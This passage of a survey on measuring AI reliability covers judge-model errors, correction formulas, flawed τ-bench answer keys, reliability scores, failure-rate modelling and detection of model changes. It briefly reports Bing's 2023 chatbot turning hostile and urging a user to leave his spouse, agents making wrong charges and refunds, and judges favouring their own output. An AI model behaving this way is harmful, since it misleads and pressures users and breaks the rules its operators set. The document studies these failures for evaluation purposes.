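A judge model can grade millions of answers, which makes it the only practical way to check most of a large service's output, but its errors are systematic. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot answer was better. That study also found that judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. These biases depend on the set-up. Kim and colleagues (2025) gave judges a separate rubric for each question and found no sign that they favoured longer answers.

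Testing whether a judge is biased towards its own outputs takes a large sample. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini graded diagnoses from several models, including its own. Two physicians agreed with its grades 78.9% of the time on its own diagnoses and 81.0% of the time on the others'. The small gap suggests little favouritism, but the physicians reviewed only ten of GPT-5-mini's own diagnoses, so the check could easily have missed a substantial bias.

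Judge models do best when they have a correct answer to compare with. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to mark answers to questions about medical images, with the correct answer supplied each time. It was at least 99.8% accurate on questions with a fixed set of answers. On free-form answers, it agreed with a human checker 96.5% of the time, although the checker was one of the researchers, not a clinician. Agreement can be lower when experts do the checking, even with a reference answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a kappa of 0.649 between a judge model and medical experts on open questions.

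Live questions have no reference answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found that LLM judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The judges did better at checking facts in hospital records (89%) than at rating mental-health counselling (73%). *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little. It recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion.

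An overall agreement figure can also hide the errors that matter most. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 HealthBench checks that physicians had already marked. Answers met most of the criteria, so a judge that always replied "met" would have agreed with the physicians most of the time but caught no failures. Some large open models came close to this. GPT-5 erred in the other direction, putting the share of criteria met nearly 19 percentage points below the physicians' figure. An operator could make the same assistant look much better or worse by changing the judge.

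Most of these judges are older than today's best models, and newer judges may well make fewer errors. But a better judge can't settle questions on which experts disagree. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as one of the field's open questions.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If an operator knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

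flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing then gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. That paper defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so anyone who borrows published figures should check whether sensitivity refers to correct answers or to failures.

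Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of answers. The true failure rate is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 260 would be failures, and the judge would flag about 208 of them. It would also flag about 292 of the 9,740 acceptable answers, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

| Specificity | True failure rate when the judge flags 5% |
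|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 97% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0% |

At 95% specificity, a perfect chatbot would produce exactly as many flags as the judge reported. At 94%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, so one of the inputs must be wrong. When failures are rare, the estimated rate depends almost entirely on specificity, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and even a small false-alarm rate produces many flags.

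Experts would have to grade about 1,100 acceptable answers to measure a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point. Even if the operator also knew the sensitivity exactly, the corrected failure rate could still be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.8%. If experts instead graded 1,100 random answers and the operator ignored the judge, the range would be narrower, about 1.7% to 3.5%. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is better than expert grading alone, which it is not when failures are rare and the judge is like this one.

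### Combining a small expert sample with a large machine sample

A better method starts from the experts' figure and uses the judge only to adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for one version, called PPI++. Applied to failures, it is:

estimate = experts' rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

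Suppose experts grade 1,000 random answers and find failures in 3.0%. The judge flags 5.8% of the same answers but only 5.0% of 100,000 others. The small sample probably contained slightly more bad answers than usual, so the estimate should be lower than the experts' 3.0%. The correction is the 0.8-point gap between the judge's two rates multiplied by a weight λ, which depends on how closely the judge's flags match the experts' grades. For the judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, λ would be about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 3.0 − 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.7%.

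The judge's false alarms largely cancel out, because they raise the failure rate it reports in both samples. Expert grades are still needed, and this judge improves precision only modestly. With a very large machine-graded sample, 1,000 expert grades would give about the same precision as 1,460 expert grades alone. With a judge that had 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, they would give about the same precision as 4,700.

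The experts' sample must be drawn at random from the same traffic as the large sample. Lee and colleagues show that combined estimates can be biased if the mix of answers differs between the two samples. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

Those error rates may differ between the systems being compared. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when grading answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by this score, so at 0.18 it magnifies any mistake in the inputs more than fivefold. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them, the worse model could rank higher with high confidence. A ranking of chatbots therefore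 needs an expert-graded sample of each one's answers, which is expensive but hard to avoid.

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

A test designer can try to avoid judging text by giving an agent a task and checking its actions. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a simulated customer asks for something such as a refund, and the grader compares the final state of a database with the correct one. But someone still has to decide what the correct state is. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the tasks by hand in *SABER*, and Rabanser and colleagues used that audit to count errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

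In one task, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was late. The airline's policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer did not want to. An agent that correctly sent nothing would have failed. Another answer key accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected one with three free bags, although both were valid. Many instructions were also ambiguous. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file, and the test accepted only one.

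Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and clarified the instructions, then tested three models on both versions of the airline tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 came last on the original tasks and first on the corrected ones. Errors in an answer key can therefore change the ranking as well as lower every model's score, because the models that would otherwise have done well lose the most points.

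Rabanser and colleagues keep only the 26 sound tasks. The best agent on Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard completes 58.8% of the full set, while the best on its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard completes 83.1% of the sound tasks. The faulty tasks also made agents seem overconfident, because some answers they were rightly sure of were graded as wrong. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the test's maintainers issued corrected tasks in March 2026.

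These mistakes remained in a public test that had only 50 airline tasks and that many researchers had used. An operator that grades thousands of live conversations a day is much less likely to find its own grading errors unless people regularly check a sample.

### Whether a general-purpose system can have a reliability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the engineering definition of reliability does not transfer directly to AI agents, because nobody has precisely defined their failures, operational profile or operating conditions. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list, so there is no fixed mix of tasks over which to average a failure rate, and its environment keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure properties such as consistency between repeated runs as a substitute until researchers can define failure and exposure more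 formally.

Pan and colleagues accept that the field has no agreed definition of failure, but they think engineers can define it for each use. T-Tech did this for its referral assistant. The failure rate for referral questions was still well defined even though the underlying model could do many other things.

The use-by-use reply is convincing where an organization controls the use. A hospital can decide what its triage assistant must never omit, and can pay clinicians to check. The reply is weaker for a public chatbot, whose users may ask about warfarin and then about a divorce without signalling the change. The supplier could sort conversations by subject and rate each subject separately, but some conversations would fit no subject, and the sorting would introduce errors. The cost of expert grading would also rise quickly, since 50 uses with 1,000 grades each would require 50,000 grades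 for every new version of the model.

Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually, so the two positions are closer than they seem. A single figure for everything a general-purpose system does remains undefined. A supplier could still calculate one, but would have to decide how much weight to give each use.

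## How the reliability of language models and agents is measured

Rabanser and colleagues measure four dimensions of reliability with twelve scores instead of a single failure rate. They took the dimensions from standards in aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

### Four dimensions and twelve scores

Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated. Robustness is how well it copes with faults and rewording, and predictability is how well it estimates when it is likely to be wrong. Safety here covers only how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm that could do. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

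| Dimension | Score | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
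| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
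| | Brier | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the violations that occur |

The consistency score averages the outcome score, the resource score and the mean of the two action scores. The robustness score averages its three parts, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. The overall score averages these three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

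The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The other was the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that remained after the audit of its answer keys. The protocol called for five runs of each task. Where possible, the researchers turned off random word sampling, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy.

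For the prompt score, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. For the environment score, the researchers renamed data fields and changed "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged rule violations, so its grading errors affect the safety scores.

In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout. The test is milder than that rate suggests because the published code retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so the agent would face a lasting failure on only about 2% of calls. This may be one reason most agents scored close to 1.

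### Two agents that succeed half the time

Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 50% chance of success on each run of every task.

| | Always the same tasks | At random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| At least one success in five runs | 50% | 97% |
| Five successes in five runs | 50% | 3% |

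The score, (2p − 1)², is 1 on each of the first agent's tasks, where p is either 1 or 0, and 0 on each of the second agent's tasks, where p is 0.5. A company could find out which tasks the first agent handles well and give it only those, while the second agent would fail customers unpredictably. But if someone can check the results easily, as programmers can with automatic tests, the second agent is more useful, because retrying would eventually solve almost every task.

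Outcome consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, but Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows its outcome consistency as 0.84, level with the best agents.

Using only five runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. Five coin tosses can't split evenly, and the random agent would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. In general, the expected excess is 4p(1 − p) / K, where K is the number of runs. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that it gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, whereas four successes in five runs now score 0.36.

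The last two rows of the table are pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all of them do. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, its expected pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass^5 is 90%. An agent with 90% accuracy can therefore have a pass^5 anywhere from 59% to 90%, and only repeated runs can determine the actual value.

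### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where agents work on the open web. Averaged over both tests, the 15 agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The scores below are from the tracker, including Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

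| Model and release | Test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
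| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Google's cheaper models improved noticeably in 13 months, by 0.10 on GAIA and 0.14 on τ-bench. The narrow range of overall scores is also partly due to the scale itself. Even a very weak agent can score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement, so a gain of 0.1 in reliability is not comparable to a gain of ten points in accuracy.

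The consistency results rest on few tasks. The published τ-bench percentages fit three runs per task, not the five in the protocol. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs on each of 26 tasks. If each task was run three times, the outcome consistency of 0.829 on Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page means that the model's runs disagreed on five tasks, and the 0.761 on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page means that they disagreed on seven. A difference of two tasks over two years is too small to show whether consistency has improved.

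On GAIA, the larger of the two tests, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was only 0.60, so two runs of the same question would disagree roughly a quarter of the time or slightly more. On both tests, agents were better at repeating the same types of action than the same order of actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.82 for types and 0.61 for order on GAIA. Varying the order may be harmless, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

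Calibration improved, but discrimination often didn't. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The newer model's confidence scores were closer to its overall accuracy but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The older model's scores would probably be more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

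Rewording reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its accuracy when the questions were reworded, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. On τ-bench, most recent models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that misreads an airline request still has only a few possible actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can start a completely different search.

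The clearest gains were in safety. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 did so on 6%, according to GPT-4o's grading. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability to the four dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

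Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its operator can find and block, while the other may fail on different tasks each time. Critics could argue that researchers should work on capability and let reliability follow, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

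The reply is convincing for general-purpose agents but weaker for a narrow, unchanging use, because harder benchmarks don't make a referral question any harder. If an assistant answered 99.99% of such questions correctly, and the test questions matched real ones, a separate consistency score would add little.

The critics also have a point about the scores themselves, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of accuracy. If an agent always claims 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Overconfident agents therefore gain predictability just by getting more answers right. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists 60.3% accuracy and 0.81 overall reliability for GPT-5.2, which was released four months before GPT-5.5. Almost two-thirds of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.2 came from predictability, and some of that probably reflects higher accuracy.

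Another objection is that some of these qualities aren't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool would be useless if it were so consistent that it produced the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users drop or reweight the dimensions that don't suit their purpose.

### Bounds on future failure-free use

HIP-LLM, the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (first published in November 2025), is meant to estimate the chance that a system will get through a stated amount of future use without a failure. None of the twelve scores provides this estimate.

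The method divides a model's work into domains, such as law and coding, and then into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It treats the domains as independent but uses results in one subdomain to adjust the estimates for others in the same domain, so good results in Python slightly raise the estimate for C++. It then weights the subdomains by the operational profile. A Python developer would put all the weight on Python, while the model's supplier would spread it across everything customers ask.

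HIP-LLM's Bayesian estimates combine test results with a prior belief about the failure rate. Because people can reasonably disagree about that belief, HIP-LLM uses a range of priors and reports the resulting range of estimates.

For a simplified example with one subdomain, suppose an assistant fails 3 of 300 graded tasks. An optimist's prior belief is equivalent to having already seen 1 failure in 100 tasks, and a pessimist's to having seen 5 in 100. Combining each belief with the results gives average failure rates of 1% and 2%. The chance that the next 50 tasks all succeed is then 62% for the optimist and 39% for the pessimist, and an honest report would give that whole range. With 30 failures in 3,000 tasks, the range would shrink to 57–61%, because the evidence would outweigh the initial disagreement.

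Earlier statistical work includes a report by Miller at Anthropic, which shows how to put confidence intervals on benchmark scores, and HiBayES, a method that models groups of related tasks. Both estimate the probability of failure, but neither predicts failure-free runs or includes an explicit operational profile.

The HIP-LLM paper tests its method on several benchmark datasets and concludes that it gives a more nuanced and standardized account of reliability than existing methods. But benchmark data can't show whether the method's bounds would hold for a live service. Testing that would require predicting failure-free periods and then counting how often they occurred.

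The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and tasks are independent draws from a fixed profile. Its developers say long conversations and agents with memory break this assumption and need different models. HIP-LLM therefore suits a question-answering service better than an agent that works all day on one project.

### Success and the length of the task

Researchers can measure how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks that it has also timed people doing. It fits a curve to the results and reports the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time.

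Toby Ord noticed that a very simple model explained METR's early data well. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, which is the constant failure rate from reliability engineering. Success then declines like the survival of radioactive atoms:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent takes, and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. One rationale is that a long task has many steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt.

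Solving for t gives the longest task on which an agent reaches a success rate q:

t = h × log₂(1/q)

For 80% success, the task length is about a third of the half-life, and for 99% it is only 1.45%. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would therefore reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than about nine minutes. If horizons double every seven months, as Ord assumed, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon did.

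Later data fit a constant failure rate less well. Aigazine reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Newer models have longer horizons, so these figures are useful for testing the constant-rate assumption but not for judging what agents can do now.

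*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how the constant-rate model lost favour. Analysts fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and lower when the rate falls during the task. Hamilton found shape values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task.

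For a given 50% horizon, a failure rate that falls during a task helps an agent on very long tasks but makes high reliability on short tasks harder to reach. The table shows the longest task an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours can complete at each success rate.

| Success rate | Constant rate | Shape 0.9 | Shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 1 h 14 min | 26 min |
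| 99% | 8.7 min | 5.4 min | 31 seconds |

The 99% row depends so heavily on the shape that it is unreliable without direct tests on short tasks. Those tests would also need very accurate grading, since a 1% error rate in the answer key would be as large as the failure rate being measured.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also disputes the new interpretation. METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can't distinguish a failure rate that falls during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its failure rate would be constant within each task, but 26% of attempts would fail in the first hour, and only 1.8% of those that had lasted ten hours would fail in the next, because nearly all the remaining attempts would be on tasks with the longer half-life. Ord had mentioned this effect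 in a footnote to the original essay, and demographers have known about it for decades.

The two explanations have different practical consequences. If the failure rate really falls during a task, an agent that has worked well for five hours deserves more trust than one that has just started. If some tasks simply suit the agent better than others, the operator should try to learn which ones and avoid giving it the rest. Running the same task repeatedly and recording the step at which each run fails would help distinguish the two explanations.

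### Conversations as survival data

The same statistics apply to a chatbot that starts well and later contradicts itself. Time is measured in turns, each consisting of one message and its reply, and failure is the first reply that is inconsistent with an earlier one. Most conversations end before the chatbot fails. Statisticians call these conversations "censored" because the number of turns the chatbot lasted is known, but how long it would have lasted is not.

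Suppose 1,000 conversations begin and 20 fail on the first turn. Many users then leave satisfied. Of the 500 conversations that reach a second turn, 15 fail on that turn. Of the 200 that reach a third turn, 10 fail on that turn.

| Turn | Conversations still going | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 2 | 500 | 15 | 3% |
| 3 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

A simple count gives 45 failures in 1,000 conversations, or 4.5%. The chance of completing three turns without a failure is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 90.3%, so a user who needs three turns faces a risk of nearly 10%. The simple count understates that risk because most users left before the later turns, where failures were more common.

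The calculation assumes that the users who left would have had the same risk as those who stayed. This is doubtful if users leave because they sense that the answers are getting worse. The rate may rise because the chatbot deteriorates as the conversation grows, or because users with difficult problems talk for longer. An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations by giving the chatbot the same question after a short conversation and after a long one.

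In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept repeating false claims after users corrected it, became hostile and urged one user to leave his spouse, all in long conversations, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Microsoft responded by limiting each session to five replies. This kept conversations within the range where the chatbot behaved better, but also ended some useful ones.

### How many tasks and repeats are enough

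*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates two sources of variation in test results. Some tasks are harder than others, and an agent can also do better or worse on the same task from one run to the next. If B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task, a test with T tasks and K runs of each has:

variance of the average score = B / T + W / (T × K)

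Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. GPT-5.5's τ-bench results imply a B of about 0.10 and a W of about 0.06. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error on the model's accuracy for tests of different sizes, assuming new tasks vary in the same way.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 26 | ±16 points |
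| 26 | 3 | 78 | ±13 points |
| 26 | 100 | 2,600 | ±12 points |
| 165 | 3 | 495 | ±5 points |
| 700 | 1 | 700 | ±3 points |

Running the 26 tasks a hundred times each would barely reduce the uncertainty, which comes mostly from having so few tasks. For measuring accuracy alone, it is better to use as many tasks as possible and run each once. About 700 tasks would be enough for a margin of error of three percentage points.

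*PhysDesignBench* (2026) shows how easily a test can seem more precise than it is. It ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering design tasks, and the average score had a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 with the set of tasks held fixed. That narrow interval reflects how the agent would do if it repeated those 26 tasks, so it doesn't measure how the agent would do on another 26, which a buyer would want to know.

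Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, and the number depends on the purpose. Running several hundred tasks three to five times each can give a reasonable average, but it can't establish that an agent is reliable on any one task. Five successes in a row rule out only success rates below 55%, with 95% confidence. Showing 99% reliability on a single task at the same confidence takes about 300 successes without a failure, by the 3/p rule, where p is the failure rate.

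*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how many runs of each agent set-up are needed before differences in score mostly reflect real differences between set-ups. If ρ is the share of variation in single-run scores that comes from real differences, the average of n runs has a reliability of nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Reaching the usual threshold of 0.8 takes 4(1 − ρ) / ρ runs of each set-up, which is four runs when ρ is 0.5 and sixteen when ρ is 0.2. Repeated runs make the comparison stable on the chosen tasks, but a different choice of tasks could still favour another set-up.

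### What field records would have to add

These are mostly laboratory measurements. τ-bench's customers are simulated, GAIA's questions have one correct answer each, and the researchers chose how often tools would fail. Each attempt was also limited to ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours and builds on its own earlier mistakes.

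To turn such scores into a reliability claim, an operator would first need to know its own operational profile. It would also need records of how often tools actually fail, when a person stepped in to rescue a task, and whether a conversation ended because the user was satisfied or had given up. Survival estimates may be badly wrong if the records don't show why conversations ended. Rescued tasks need a separate label because an agent that is often rescued can otherwise look as reliable as one that works alone.

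Live traffic rarely contains exact repeats, so an operator can't directly tell from it whether an agent would have succeeded on a second attempt. The operator could instead take a random sample of real requests and rerun each one several times on a copy of its database, so that no real money is refunded by mistake. The sample would reflect the mix of tasks in live traffic, and experts could grade the results. Requests that depend on a customer's replies are harder to rerun, because someone has to simulate those replies.

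## How to detect that a deployed system has got worse

To keep a measured failure rate current, an operator has to notice when failures become more common, and the best way to do that depends on what has changed.

### What can change

T-Tech's referral assistant could start giving more wrong answers because of a change in customers' questions, in the right answers, in the model and the software that runs it, or in customers' habits.

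Statisticians call a change in the inputs "covariate shift" or "data drift", and a change in the right answers to the same inputs "concept drift". Dolin and colleagues add "label shift", a change in the mix of right answers, as when winter raises the share of patients who have flu.

| What changes | Example | Visible without graded outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More questions about a new bonus | Yes, by comparing requests over time |
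| Right answers | The company cuts the bonus | No, unless someone reports the new rule |
| Model or serving software | The supplier swaps the model | Usually, by rerunning the same prompts |
| User behaviour | Customers stop checking the answers | Partly, from message length or repeat contacts |

User behaviour is the least studied of these. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how to document changes in people's habits as they use a system, and the question is still open.

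When operators have no correct answers to check a system's predictions against, they treat drift in its inputs or predictions as a sign of worse performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works.

Monitoring changes in the inputs can raise false alarms and miss real failures. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of questions about bonus amounts and 5% of questions about eligibility, and customers ask equal numbers of each, so it fails 3% of the time overall. If questions about amounts grow to 80% of the total, the inputs have shifted a lot, but the failure rate falls to 1.8%. If the company instead cuts the bonus without updating the documents, the inputs look the same, but every answer about the amount is wrong.

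### Rerunning fixed prompts

The simplest check is to rerun the same prompts on a schedule, with the same settings and answer key, and compare the scores. A change larger than chance must then come from the model, its instructions, the surrounding software or the grader.

Small test sets give weak evidence that a system has got worse. With 500 prompts and a failure rate of 2%, the operator expects ten failures per run. If failures are independent, about one run in twenty will have 16 or more even when the system hasn't changed. An operator who treats 16 failures as a sign of decline would miss a doubling of the failure rate about one time in six. The comparison is more sensitive if the system usually fails on the same prompts, because new failures are then easier to notice.

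Cost also limits monitoring, at least for outsiders. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that for its own product, but someone who wanted to monitor hundreds of services could not.

Fixed prompts also go out of date. A set written before the bonus changed may have the wrong answer key, and it will not cover features added since.

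### Testing whether the model is the same

Companies often reach a model through an endpoint, an address their software sends requests to. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two endpoints serve the same model, or whether one endpoint still serves the same model as last month.

The tester sends the same prompts to two endpoints, collects several answers to each prompt, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same endpoint match at 12 of 50 positions on average, for each endpoint, and two answers from different endpoints match at 9. The distance between the endpoints is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be about zero if both endpoints served the same model.

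To find out if chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the endpoints differ.

Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77% chance of detecting a modified model from about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. The modifications included quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. They then used the test, at less than a dollar per audit, to check 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published.

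However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the same test usually had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantisation in smaller models. The test could also give large distances between two copies of the same model, because providers run models with different software. A provider could try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but the tester needs full access to a reference copy of the model.

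A much cheaper test uses log probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. They average each token's log probability across the repeats and compare the averages with earlier ones, then shuffle the results between the two periods to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The method can detect a single step of further training.

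Researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. The method also depends on providers supplying log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned them.

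Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes using only the tokens a model outputs. They turn off random sampling and search for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely, so that tiny variations in the computation decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one of them clearly more likely.

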